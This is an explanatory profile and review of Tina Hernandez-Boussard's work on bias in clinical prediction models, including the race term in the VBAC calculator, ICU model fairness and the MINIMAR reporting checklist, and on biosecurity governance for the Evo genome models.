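# Tina Hernandez-Boussard on Governing AI in Medicine and Biosecurity

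## Her career and the problem of bias in medical prediction

Tina Hernandez-Boussard is a professor of medicine and biomedical data science at Stanford University who works on standards for reporting, testing and regulating medical AI. Much of that work concerns bias, which is systematic error in data or a model that makes results less accurate or more harmful for some groups of patients. In 2020 she and her co-authors proposed MINIMAR, a list of what developers should disclose about a medical model. She later led the ethics and safety work on the Evo genome models, which are trained on DNA, and in 2024 she co-wrote a policy forum in *Science* on AI and biosecurity. Since 2025 she has also written on generative AI in medicine.

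She trained as a scientist and is not a physician, although some event pages credit her with an MD. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Tina Hernandez-Boussard* lists bachelor's degrees in psychology and biology from the University of California, Irvine (1991), a master of public health in epidemiology from Yale (1993), a doctorate in computational biology from Université Claude Bernard in Lyon (1999), and a Stanford master's in health services research, the study of how health systems deliver and pay for care (2013).

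She earned that last degree well into her Stanford career. According to Stanford University's *Not her first rodeo*, a profile based on interviews with her, she worked as an epidemiologist in Europe after Yale and joined Stanford in 1999 as a staff scientist, building databases of gene expression, the measurements that show which genes are active in a tissue. She later moved to the surgery department to build tools from clinical data in electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files of patients' diagnoses, tests, treatments and notes. In pain management, for example, a model can help choose a patient's treatment by searching past records for patterns in how people with different histories responded to medication. WIA Report's *A Half Dozen Women Who Are Taking on New Faculty Assignments* (2020) noted her promotion to associate professor. She has since become a full professor.

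### Advisory and university posts

Her first federal policy role was on the national advisory council of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funds research on the safety and quality of American health care. According to AHRQ's *National Advisory Council for Healthcare Research and Quality*, the council advises the agency's director and the US health secretary on research priorities. It cannot make rules. AHRQ's *Meeting Minutes, July 2018* list Hernandez-Boussard among the new members. The *National Advisory Council Meeting Minutes, March 2020* list her as chair, and the *Meeting Minutes, November 2020* record that she would leave the council after that session. The following spring, the agency convened a separate group on how to invest in measuring the quality of care, and AHRQ's *Subcommittee of the National Advisory Council on Healthcare Quality Measurement* lists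 her as a subject matter expert.

Most of her brief remarks in the minutes concern what health data leave out. In 2018 she wanted researchers to be able to link the same patient across studies, so that they could follow that person through the whole course of care. AHRQ's *Meeting Minutes, November 2019* records that, in a session on the social conditions that affect health, she called for more detailed data from diverse populations and places, including data from outside the health care system. She also asked how anyone would use such sensitive data. At the same meeting another member, Edmondo Robinson, cautioned that new technologies might be "baking in" biases through their algorithms.

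She is associate dean of research at the Stanford School of Medicine and held that title by 2024, when the conference organizer PMWC listed it. She is also one of the leaders of RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health), which Stanford Medicine and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, announced on June 14, 2023, with the medical school's dean, Lloyd Minor, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li at its head (Stanford HAI, 2023). *RAISE Health inaugural seed grant recipients announced* (Armitage, 2025) reported five modest first grants of up to $100,000 each. Stanford Medicine's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* lists Hernandez-Boussard as a main investigator on a project to build a health index that counts socioeconomic factors alongside physical and mental illness.

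### How a clinical prediction model works

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient will have a particular medical outcome. Its developers fit a formula to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then check it on patients whose records were not used in the fitting. A clinician then enters a new patient's details and gets the probability as a percentage.

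When Hernandez-Boussard explains bias to a general audience, she uses the example of a simple calculator for pregnant women who have already had a cesarean. Such a woman can schedule another cesarean or go into labor and attempt a vaginal birth, which may end in an unplanned cesarean and carries a risk that the old scar reopens. Obstetricians use the calculator to estimate her chance of success if she attempts a vaginal birth. Grobman, Lai and colleagues (2007), in *Development of a Nomogram for Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery*, built the first version using data from 7,660 women who had attempted a vaginal birth after a cesarean at 19 academic centers. Its six inputs were age, body mass index, ethnicity, any earlier vaginal birth, any earlier vaginal birth after a cesarean, and whether the reason for the cesarean might recur.

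The formula is a logistic regression. It turns each input into a number x, multiplies that number by a weight w, and adds up the results to get the logarithm of the odds of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of a vaginal birth. Training means finding the weights that best fit the known outcomes. In any model, the weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

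In *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean in Term Gestations*, Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the calculator without race. They randomly divided 11,687 women from the registry used for the first version into a training set and a test set. Of these women, 74 percent had given birth vaginally. Using the training set, they discarded candidate inputs that had no statistically significant link to the outcome. They then checked how well the resulting formula performed on the test set, which had not been used to build it.

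Such a test can measure discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The new calculator scored 0.75 on the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This means that if one woman who had a vaginal birth and one who did not are picked at random, the model will give the first a higher probability about three times in four, compared with one in two for guessing. Calibration is a separate measure of how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates, so that of 100 women with a score of 60 percent, about 60 should have a vaginal birth. A calculator that gave every woman in the registry a score of 74 percent would be right on average but could not distinguish women who were more likely to have a vaginal birth from those who were less likely.

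The test set came from the same hospitals and years as the training set, so it could not show how well the model would work elsewhere. That requires external validation, a test on patients from a place or period that supplied none of the training data. Costantine, Fox and colleagues (2009) tested the original version on a different cohort in *Validation of the prediction model for success of vaginal birth after cesarean*. Such tests become more necessary as the training data age. The current official calculator, the MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, still uses data on births from 1999 to 2002, and its page carries a warning to clinicians not to base a decision on it alone.

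### Race in the birth calculator

The calculator predicts vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean, as both Grobman papers make clear. Stanford's profile of Hernandez-Boussard instead describes a tool for predicting bad outcomes of cesareans in women who had earlier given birth vaginally. The sentence is the profile writer's paraphrase, so the error may not be Hernandez-Boussard's. The mistake matters because it reverses the harm. The calculator understated a Black woman's chance of a vaginal birth, which steered her toward another cesarean, whereas the profile's description implies that she would get an exaggerated warning about cesareans.

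Consumer Reports, in *Taking Race Out of an Equation for Childbirth* (2021), showed the size of the effect for one woman, Torri Mockler, whose mother is Black and Native American and whose father is white. Her obstetrician had entered her as African American in 2018. Using her age at the time, her height and her weight, the reporter got a 49.5 percent chance of success with that entry and 65.7 percent without it. The race entry alone roughly halved her odds, from about 1.9 to just under 1. Halving the odds lowers a 90 percent chance by only about 8 points, but it lowers a chance close to 60 percent by around 17 points, the largest drop possible.

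Sixty percent was also roughly the cutoff many clinicians used. As Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues explain in *Automating Racism* (2024), earlier research had found that women who attempted labor with scores below 60 percent had twice the complications of similar women who scheduled a cesarean. The cutoff therefore had a safety rationale, but race could determine whether a woman met it. Between April 2019 and October 2020, Rubashkin's team interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites and recorded 14 prenatal visits. One obstetrician described a policy of cesareans for anyone under 63 percent. A patient with a Hispanic mother and a white father scored 40 or 56 percent depending on which race or ethnicity her doctor selected, and the doctor suggested recording her as white. A Black patient who scored 12 percent still had her obstetrician's support, and she gave birth vaginally.

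The formula gave weight to race because white women in the registry succeeded more often, and a regression will use any input that helps it fit the outcomes. Hernandez-Boussard objects that race was a proxy for a cause the formula left out, chronic hypertension. Such a proxy gives a Black woman with normal blood pressure a score that is too low and a white woman with hypertension one that is too high.

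The papers support her only in part. The 2021 version drops race, adds hypertension that requires medication, and ranks patients as well as the old one did (both have an AUC of 0.75), so race was unnecessary for ranking. But other inputs changed too (height and weight replaced body mass index), so the result doesn't show that race had been measuring hypertension. Darshali Vyas, a physician who had criticized the calculator in a 2019 paper, told Consumer Reports that the racial gap reflected unequal income and access to good care. The study the calculator drew on had also linked success to private insurance and marriage, but the developers left both out and kept race. Race probably stood in for several things, including hypertension.

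The profile also wrongly states that nobody had collected data on chronic hypertension. The error changes the lesson, because the registry already held those data and the 2007 formula did not use them. Murthy (2022) points out in *Race/Ethnicity and VBAC Calculator*, a talk for New York City's health department, that the revised calculator used the same study population as the old one.

It is harder to say how much harm the race entry did. Consumer Reports described a study of women who attempted labor at Boston Medical Center in 2017 and 2018. Among the Black women who gave birth vaginally, 44 percent had scores below 60 percent when the formula included race, compared with 12 percent when it did not. Those figures cover only women who succeeded, and removing race also raises the scores of women who would not have succeeded. *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after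 cesarean delivery* provides better evidence that the old scores were too low, because it found that the 2007 calculator underestimated success among Black and Hispanic patients at an urban hospital.

*Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) compared US births before and after the 2021 revision and found no change in the rates of attempted or successful vaginal birth, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. This casts some doubt on the claim by Rubashkin and colleagues that the calculator led to fewer attempts among minority patients, an effect that their interviews at four sites could not have measured. Both studies could still be right. Some of the clinicians Rubashkin's team interviewed had already stopped using the calculator or had begun entering every patient as white, and strict rules at a few hospitals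 might do real harm without changing the national rate.

Hikade and colleagues also found that attempts still succeeded less often among Black women (67.0 percent) than among white women (77.2 percent). Unless the remaining inputs account for that gap, a calculator without race will on average overestimate Black women's chances of success. Overall calibration can look excellent despite this error, which is a good reason to check calibration within each group. Rubashkin (2022) also objects to the revised calculator, arguing that its use has never been race neutral, even now. According to Murthy's summary, one argument is that the new version treats every earlier cesarean as medically necessary, when racism may have led to more unnecessary ones among Black and Hispanic women. Deleting the race variable would not remove any such effect from the data.

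### Larger models and missing patients

Anyone could find the race term in the birth calculator, because it was one of six inputs. A large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write, may have billions of weights, none of them labeled. Developers can also fine-tune an LLM, which means training it further on new data. If a hospital fine-tuned one on its own clinical notes, the model would pick up any gaps and habits in those notes.

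Hernandez-Boussard told Stanford that she once trained models on perhaps 300 patients and could give a patient a 70 percent chance of a bad outcome, whereas now she can be "96 percent sure". The figures are illustrative, and the higher one is an improvement only if it is calibrated. She worries that the more accurate people believe a tool to be, the more readily they follow it, even for patients who are nothing like the average patient in the training data. If those data include very few Latino patients, a model estimates the effect of being Latino from a handful of cases and can get it badly wrong. She expects the problem to be worst in rural areas with few doctors, where the savings from AI are most tempting and the local population is least likely to be in the data.

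Hernandez-Boussard draws on her own childhood to explain how people go missing from health data. She grew up in Bishop, a small town in rural California, in a family without medical insurance, and remembers seeing a doctor twice. Otherwise the family turned to neighbors, friends or veterinarians. Children with so little medical care leave almost no trace in health records. Some people also stay out of the data by choice. "They don't trust the system," she says of marginalized groups, citing the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service deliberately left 399 Black men with syphilis untreated. She recommends that researchers go where people already gather, such as churches, barbershops or Bishop's annual mule festival, and work through someone the community knows. She began a program with Native Americans by calling a friend at the local Indian Health Center.

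She makes a related argument about who decides what a model is for. *Dr. Tina Hernandez-Boussard* (Ms., 2022) recounts that a hospital asked her team for an algorithm to predict which patients would miss appointments. The team asked why the hospital wanted to predict missed appointments when it could use the data to find out what kept patients away. More data would not have settled that question, nor would it have fixed the birth calculator, because its developers already had the hypertension records and chose race instead.

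## Reporting standards and bias studies for clinical prediction models, 2020 to 2023

Papers on new clinical prediction models often omitted the demographics of the patients whose records the developers had used. Many of these models rely on machine learning, in which software determines which inputs matter, a choice clinicians once made by hand. *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models* (Bozkurt, Cahan and colleagues, 2020) measured how common this omission was. The team, which included Hernandez-Boussard, searched PubMed for papers from 2015 to 2019 that applied machine learning to electronic health record data to improve clinical decisions, and reviewed 164 studies.

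Of these studies, 79 percent reported patients' ages and 76 percent their gender, but only 36 percent reported race or ethnicity and 8 percent socioeconomic status. Papers that mentioned these characteristics often left out whether the model used them as inputs. Only 12 percent of the models had been externally validated, and 17 percent of the studies released their code.

Compared with the US population, the patients in these studies were more often white or Black and less often Hispanic. This is consistent with Hernandez-Boussard's worry about models trained on too few Latino patients, but not with the common assumption that medical data always underrepresent Black patients. The comparison covers only studies that reported race or ethnicity, so the makeup of patients in the other 64 percent is unknown.

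### The MINIMAR checklist

Hernandez-Boussard, Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) proposed a 21-item disclosure checklist as a remedy in *MINIMAR (MINimum Information for Medical AI Reporting)*. The four authors, all at Stanford, pointed to the short checklists that researchers already used for clinical trials and gene-expression experiments. They filled in their own checklist for two published models, including one described by Rajkomar and colleagues (2018) that used neural networks to predict hospital patients' outcomes.

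| Part | Item | Entry for the 2018 hospital model |
|---|---|---|
| Population and setting | Population that supplied the sample | All patients |
| | Type of hospital or clinic | Two US academic medical centers |
| | Data source | EHRs |
| | Rules for including patients | Adults with stays of at least 24 hours |
| Patient demographics | Age | Median of about 56 |
| | Sex | 55 percent female |
| | Race | No information |
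| | Ethnicity | No information |
| | Socioeconomic status, or a stand-in such as insurance | No information |
| Model architecture | Output | Death in the hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, length of stay, discharge status |
| | Intended user | Hospitals, for managing care |
| | Task (classification or prediction) | Prediction |
| | Type of algorithm | Several kinds of neural network |
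| | Input variables and how the model uses them | Full details |
| | "Gold standard" (the known answers for training and testing) | Deaths, readmissions and diagnosis codes in the EHRs |
| | Division of the data | 80 percent training, 10 percent validation, 10 percent testing |
| | Handling of missing data | No information |
| Model evaluation | Optimization (how developers tuned the model) | Full details |
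| | Internal validation | Test on records held back from training |
| | External validation | None |
| | Sharing of code and data | Code public, data not |

A hospital considering this model can learn from the table what the model predicts and that its developers had not tested it on data from another setting. But a hospital with many Black or poor patients cannot tell from the table whether the training data included enough people like them.

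The items for output and intended user address a failure that had already happened. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues cite a model that predicted the cost of care but that health systems used as if it predicted the need for care. As a result, intensive support went to patients who brought in higher payments rather than to those who were sicker.

The paper's other example, a model of pain after surgery, includes every demographic entry: 69 percent of the patients were white, 13.2 percent Hispanic and 3.1 percent Black. But MINIMAR has no item for the total number of patients, so three percent could mean about 30 people out of 1,000, too few to learn much from, or about 3,000 out of 100,000. The paper's text calls for overall performance figures, but none of the 21 items covers performance within each group. A developer could complete the whole list without revealing that a model worked badly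 for Black patients.

### An intensive-care model at a second hospital

Two years later, in *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) looked for that kind of failure in a neural network that Harutyunyan and colleagues had built to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die before leaving the hospital. Its inputs are 17 variables, such as heart rate and blood glucose, from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Several dozen teams had already used the model as a benchmark for their own models without reporting any check for fairness.

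Röösli's team reran the model on the Boston data and got an AUC of 0.861, almost the same as its developers' 0.862. They then tested it on the records of 6,066 Stanford patients from 2014 to 2019. They also retrained it on Stanford data and tested the new version there.

| Measure | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Retrained model at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
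| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Recall (share of deaths that the model flagged) | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who died) | 61.8% | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Actual death rate | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The Boston model seems to have performed about as well at Stanford, with a slightly lower AUC and slightly higher accuracy. But accuracy is not very informative when only one patient in ten dies. A program that predicted survival for everyone at Stanford would have been right 89.8 percent of the time, less than one percentage point below the model. Of every 1,000 intensive care stays, about 102 ended in death. The model flagged about 19 of those and missed 83, and it raised about 10 false alarms.

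The model's low recall is partly due to its cutoff. Röösli and colleagues kept the benchmark's rule of flagging a patient only when the predicted risk reached 50 percent. Few patients reach that level when deaths are rare, and even fewer do when a model underestimates risk, as this one did at Stanford (7.0 percent on average, against an actual 10.2 percent). AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it can stay high even when the model misses four in five deaths. The recall figures apply only to the published cutoff, and a hospital could catch more of these deaths by lowering it, though it would also get more false alarms.

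That price would be higher at Stanford than in Boston. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between false alarms and missed deaths across all cutoffs, fell from 0.499 to 0.408. (Guessing would score about 0.10 at Stanford, the same as the death rate.)

The model also performed worse for some groups than for others. In the Boston data, privately insured patients and those on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, died at almost the same rate (8.3 and 8.5 percent), but the model was distinctly worse at predicting which Medicaid patients would die. That gap disappeared when the team applied the model at Stanford, then returned after they retrained it on local data. The gap between Black and white patients appeared in all three tests. Retraining raised the overall AUC but made predictions for Black patients worse relative to other groups.

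A shortage of Black patients in the data cannot fully explain the model's poor predictions for them. The Boston records covered 1,480 Black patients, 568 Hispanic patients and 437 Asian patients, and predictions for the two smaller groups were not as poor. Röösli and colleagues leave the cause open. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because only 354 of the Stanford stays were by Black patients, with about 33 deaths at a death rate of 9.3 percent, and the test of the retrained model used only part of the Stanford data.

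The retrained model's average predicted risk matched the actual death rate more closely for Black patients than for any other group, but the model was very poor at telling which Black patients would die. Someone who checked only this measure of calibration would have concluded that the model served Black patients best.

Besides its small numbers, the study is limited to two affluent teaching hospitals, so it cannot show what would happen in a poor or rural one. The Stanford records are newer than the Boston ones, which may explain some of the change in performance. The model is a research benchmark, so any harm to patients is hypothetical. Even so, the study is a strong argument against judging a model by one overall score.

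### From reporting to practice

Röösli and colleagues recommended MINIMAR, but they also wanted journals to go further than existing guidelines by requiring authors to state how common each outcome was and, when one was rare, to report measures in addition to accuracy and AUC. Better reporting would still not determine what developers and hospitals should do about a bad result.

Ng, Kapur and colleagues (2022) argued in *The AI life cycle* that the ethical effects of a medical algorithm need to be assessed at every phase, from creating the data to using the model, so that algorithms narrow inequalities instead of widening them. Hernandez-Boussard wrote the paper with a Stanford colleague and two staff members of All of Us, a National Institutes of Health research program.

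A federal panel worked out a similar idea in more detail. In the fall of 2020, AHRQ, which Hernandez-Boussard had been advising, received a letter from Congress about the role of clinical algorithms in racial and ethnic bias. The agency commissioned an evidence review and, with other federal health bodies, recruited a panel of nine people from different backgrounds. The panel heard from experts at a two-day public meeting and took comments on its draft from patients and the public. Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues published the results in December 2023 in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*. Hernandez-Boussard was one of the 21 authors.

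The framework divides an algorithm's life into five phases: defining the problem, choosing the data, building and validating the model, putting it to use, and monitoring it until someone updates or withdraws it. Because the first phase is defining the problem, the framework covers cases such as the hospital that wanted to predict missed appointments. Under the five principles, which apply in every phase, those responsible should promote equity, make algorithms transparent and explainable, involve patients and communities, be explicit about fairness and its trade-offs, and accept accountability for the outcomes.

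The panel attached more specific duties to these principles, which are hard to dispute or enforce as stated. Hospitals should not deploy an algorithm until someone has validated it on the population it will affect, and institutions with few resources should get help with validation. Patients should know when an algorithm plays a part in their care and how well it works for people like them. Organizations should withdraw unfair algorithms, and people harmed by them should have redress. Under these rules, a hospital would have had to check the intensive-care model for the gap between Black and white patients before using it.

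Chin and colleagues also admit that developers cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients in one group will need extra care, and 10 of 100 in another. A perfect model would flag exactly those patients, so its error rates would be equal across the groups, but it would flag a larger share of the first group. Flagging 15 in each group would equalize the shares but leave at least five patients in the first group without care they need. The panel recommends judging algorithms by clinical outcomes and by who gets resources, and it wants developers to state their trade-offs openly. It does not settle which definition should take priority when they conflict.

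All of these checks require data on race. Hernandez-Boussard objects to the use of race in the birth calculator, but a developer can record race to find out which patients a model fails without making it an input. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, published two months earlier, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) reject "race-based" medicine, which treats race as a proxy for biological differences. They favor a "race-aware" approach that considers social and environmental causes of ill health, including structural racism.

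The panel had no power to impose its principles, and it had little research to work from. Chin and colleagues say the evidence review showed how limited knowledge of health care algorithms was, which made the views of experts and patients especially important to the recommendations. The HHS Office of Minority Health still promotes the principles on its page *Evolving Perspectives on Healthcare Algorithmic and Artificial Intelligence Bias*, last reviewed in June 2025.

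### MINIMAR's standing and uptake

Chin and colleagues also criticize existing reporting guidelines for lacking concrete ways to report on fairness. The criticism applies to MINIMAR, which covers who was in the data but has no item on whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

MINIMAR also has less authority than some other guidelines. It was presented as a "starting point" for discussion, not as the outcome of a formal consensus. By contrast, 151 experts took part in the consensus process for DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical trials of decision-support systems. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Crossnohere, Elsaid and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 frameworks and linked four of them, not including MINIMAR, to professional organizations.

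CONSORT-AI extends a long-established checklist for reporting randomized trials. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes it as an international consensus guideline and notes that acceptance depends on journals, many of which already required authors to follow the original CONSORT. Unlike MINIMAR, it applies only when researchers test an AI system in a trial. The people in a trial may also be quite different from the people in the training data, so full demographics for the trial patients would not make up for missing demographics in the training data. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* looked at 27 models for classifying eye conditions and found that only 7 studies reported the age and gender of the training patients, and only 5 reported race or ethnicity.

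MI-CLAIM (Minimum Information about Clinical Artificial Intelligence Modeling) is a closer match because it also covers how developers build a model. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* groups the two as aids for tracing where data came from and reproducing results.

Guidelines developed by formal consensus have not guaranteed compliance either. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines' Adherence in Nephrology* (Salybekov, Wolfien and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 41 randomized trials of machine learning. None met every CONSORT-AI standard, and 38 included no analysis of the system's errors. MINIMAR's informal origins are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that authors omit information.

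Reviewers have since used MINIMAR to score papers, including studies of LLMs, which were barely used in medicine when it was written. Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, applied it to 67 studies of LLMs that look up documents before answering. Overall adherence was 62.3 percent. It was 87.3 percent for model architecture and 89.2 percent for evaluation, but only 55.3 percent for population and setting and 6.6 percent for demographics. The demographics figure overstates the problem, because many of the studies were proofs of concept without real patient data.

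That excuse does not apply to the 40 studies in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (Huang, Tse and colleagues, 2026), which all used text from the real care of children. Sixty percent met the reporting item for age, 37.5 percent for sex, 15 percent for race and 7.5 percent for socioeconomic status. None of these shares is higher than in the 2020 review by Bozkurt and colleagues, and most are much lower. The two reviews cover different fields, so the difference doesn't establish a decline, but nothing in them suggests that MINIMAR has made demographic reporting routine.

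Only one of the 40 studies met every item, and it was also the only one to test for bias across patient groups. Its lead author, Yair Bannett, is a co-author of the review.

Huang and colleagues credit 39 of the 40 studies with reporting external validation, whereas only 12 percent of the models in the 2020 review had undergone it. Much of that difference probably comes from the technology. Thirty of the studies ran an existing LLM on their own records without further training, which is almost by definition a test on data from another setting. None of the 40 evaluated an LLM as part of clinicians' everyday work.

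Both teams of reviewers state that MINIMAR measures how complete a report is, not how good the research is. Miao and colleagues therefore devised a second scale for rigor, clinical relevance and transparency, on which the same 67 studies averaged 9.43 out of 10. *Machine Learning for Predicting Stroke Risk Stratification Using Multiomics Data* takes a more conventional approach, using MINIMAR to assess reporting and a separate tool, PROBAST, to assess each study's risk of bias.

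Stronger incentives might improve reporting more than another checklist would. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a later review, again found demographic information missing from many clinical AI studies. It recommends that funders make standardized demographic reporting a condition of their grants and set minimum levels of representation.

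## Genome models and the case for biosecurity law, 2024 to 2026

Hernandez-Boussard advised the Evo genome model team, which deliberately left out some training data so that the models would not learn about viruses that infect people. In her work on clinical prediction models, by contrast, she treated missing data as a fault to correct.

Evo is a biological model, meaning an AI model trained on, or able to work with, large amounts of biological data such as DNA. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Palo Alto, developed it with Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, and first described it in early 2024. It works much like an LLM, except that its text is DNA, which has an alphabet of four chemical letters. Given a stretch of DNA, Evo assigns a probability to each letter that could come next, and training adjusts the weights so that the letter that really does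 come next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term after the first is the probability of one letter given all the letters before it. A biologist can use the result to judge a mutation. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that makes a gene's sequence much less probable is more likely to be harmful. Researchers can also have the model write new DNA one letter at a time.

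Nguyen, Poli and colleagues describe the first version of Evo, which has 7 billion weights, in *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*. They trained it on 2.7 million genomes from bacteria, similar single-celled organisms, and bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Arc Institute's *Evo*, the team obtained a working gene-editing system after testing only 11 of the model's designs. But the model's million-letter sequences had only the general layout of a genome and lacked many of the genes that complete genomes normally contain. Nguyen and colleagues compared these sequences to a "blurry image".

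Evo 2 followed in February 2025. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues scaled the model up to 40.3 billion weights and 9.3 trillion letters of training data, which now included the genomes of plants, animals and humans. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was more than 90 percent accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

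### Excluded viruses and published weights

Arc Institute credits Hernandez-Boussard, postdoctoral scholar Madelena Ng and doctoral student Ashley Lewis with investigating Evo's ethics and safety, including possible risks and precautions. Hernandez-Boussard and members of her lab also advised on Evo 2.

The main precaution in both models was data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous data out of training. The developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They then published the models' weights.

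Those two decisions are connected because an open model's safeguards have to be in place before release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who make them, but anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it without permission. Nguyen and colleagues said they published the weights to be transparent and to start a discussion with other scientists, and they called for clear guidelines for the field. By the time *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper in 2026, nobody could have recalled the models, which users had downloaded more than 100,000 times from one site alone, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

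Brixi and colleagues checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses were unrelated to the effects that laboratories had measured. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the output was effectively random. These results are good evidence about the model as released. The team also took up Hernandez-Boussard's older subject and found that Evo 2 worked about equally well on genetic variants from different human populations.

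### The 2024 policy forum

The safety work on Evo was voluntary. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), a policy forum in *Science*, argued that governments should require such work. The article has ten authors, with Doni Bloomfield and Jaspreet Pannu contributing equally as first authors. Three of the ten, Hernandez-Boussard, Ng and Lewis, had also co-written the Evo paper, as the article discloses, so they had just done the kind of voluntary safety work that it calls insufficient. The position is shared by all ten, but its main public advocates have been two other authors, Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero, the director and deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

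Bloomfield and colleagues did not think that the models of 2024 could contribute much to creating a pandemic pathogen, but they thought that the ingredients for a model that could "may already exist or soon will". Some developers had already signed a statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign, promising to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The statement had 175 signatories, according to Time. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed it but argued against relying on it because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there was no standard way to assess the risk. They pointed out that society does not rely on scientists' promises to protect research subjects or to keep the handling of live Ebola virus safe.

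They wanted the rules to cover only two classes of model at first. The first was models trained on very large quantities of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. The second was models trained with less computing but on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread. Regulators would have limited freedom to change these definitions. The authors thought the rules might eventually need to cover AI systems that can run laboratory experiments by themselves.

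Under the proposal, a US federal agency could require an independent test for dangerous capabilities before a model is released, and could impose safety measures if the results justified them. The agency would work with the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing models. Because directly testing whether a model can help make a pathogen might itself be dangerous, evaluators could use harmless proxies, such as testing whether an AI-run laboratory can make a benign microbe without human help. Officials would set the threshold for concern in advance, perhaps as the share of the work that the AI has automated.

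If a model crossed a threshold, officials would decide "with a presumption toward openness" whether to limit access to it. The authors think published weights need special attention because fine-tuning after release can weaken data exclusion.

The rules would apply to private companies as well as federally funded laboratories, since companies build some of the leading models. The authors wanted other countries to adopt similar rules but saw the United States as a promising place to start. They looked at 59 publications on biological models and found that 58 percent had at least one US author, as did 18 of the 20 models that had used the most computing power.

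### The computing threshold

The first class has a number attached, which makes it possible to check which models belong to it. Training a model takes roughly this many operations:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × units of training data

For Evo and Evo 2 the units are DNA letters. The 6 arises because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. For Evo 2 the sum is:

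6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴

This matches the figure that Brixi and colleagues give, and it is about 1/44 of the threshold. They estimate that other models, like Evo 2, also fell below the threshold.

| Model | Type of data | Training operations | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | DNA | 1.26 × 10²² | 7,900 |
| xTrimo (largest version) | Proteins | 6.00 × 10²³ | 170 |
| ESM 3 (largest version) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 93 |
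| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | Text | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 |

A successor to Evo 2 could reach the 10²⁶ threshold with about 270 billion weights and 62 trillion letters of training data, nearly seven times as many of each as Evo 2. Evo 2 used more than 100 times as much computing as Evo, and another increase of that size would pass the threshold. The fact that the first class was empty in 2024 did not undermine the proposal, which was meant to put rules in place before the dangerous models arrived.

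Until then, only the second class can cover specialized models, and Evo 2 would probably fall outside that one too, because its training data are public and omit the most sensitive viruses. A law that followed the forum's wording would therefore probably not have required any evaluation of Evo 2. That may be the right result, given how badly the model did on human viruses, but the tests that showed this were voluntary.

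The second class is also much vaguer. Bloomfield and colleagues set no minimum amount of computing for it and leave regulators to decide which data are especially sensitive. Because the data must not be widely accessible, someone who published a sensitive dataset could take every model trained on it out of the class. The scope of the class thus depends a good deal on how such data are shared. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the US government develop best practices for sharing large new datasets on dangerous pathogens, but they give this only a few lines.

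The figure of 10²⁶ came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's training compute was more than 20 times that lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

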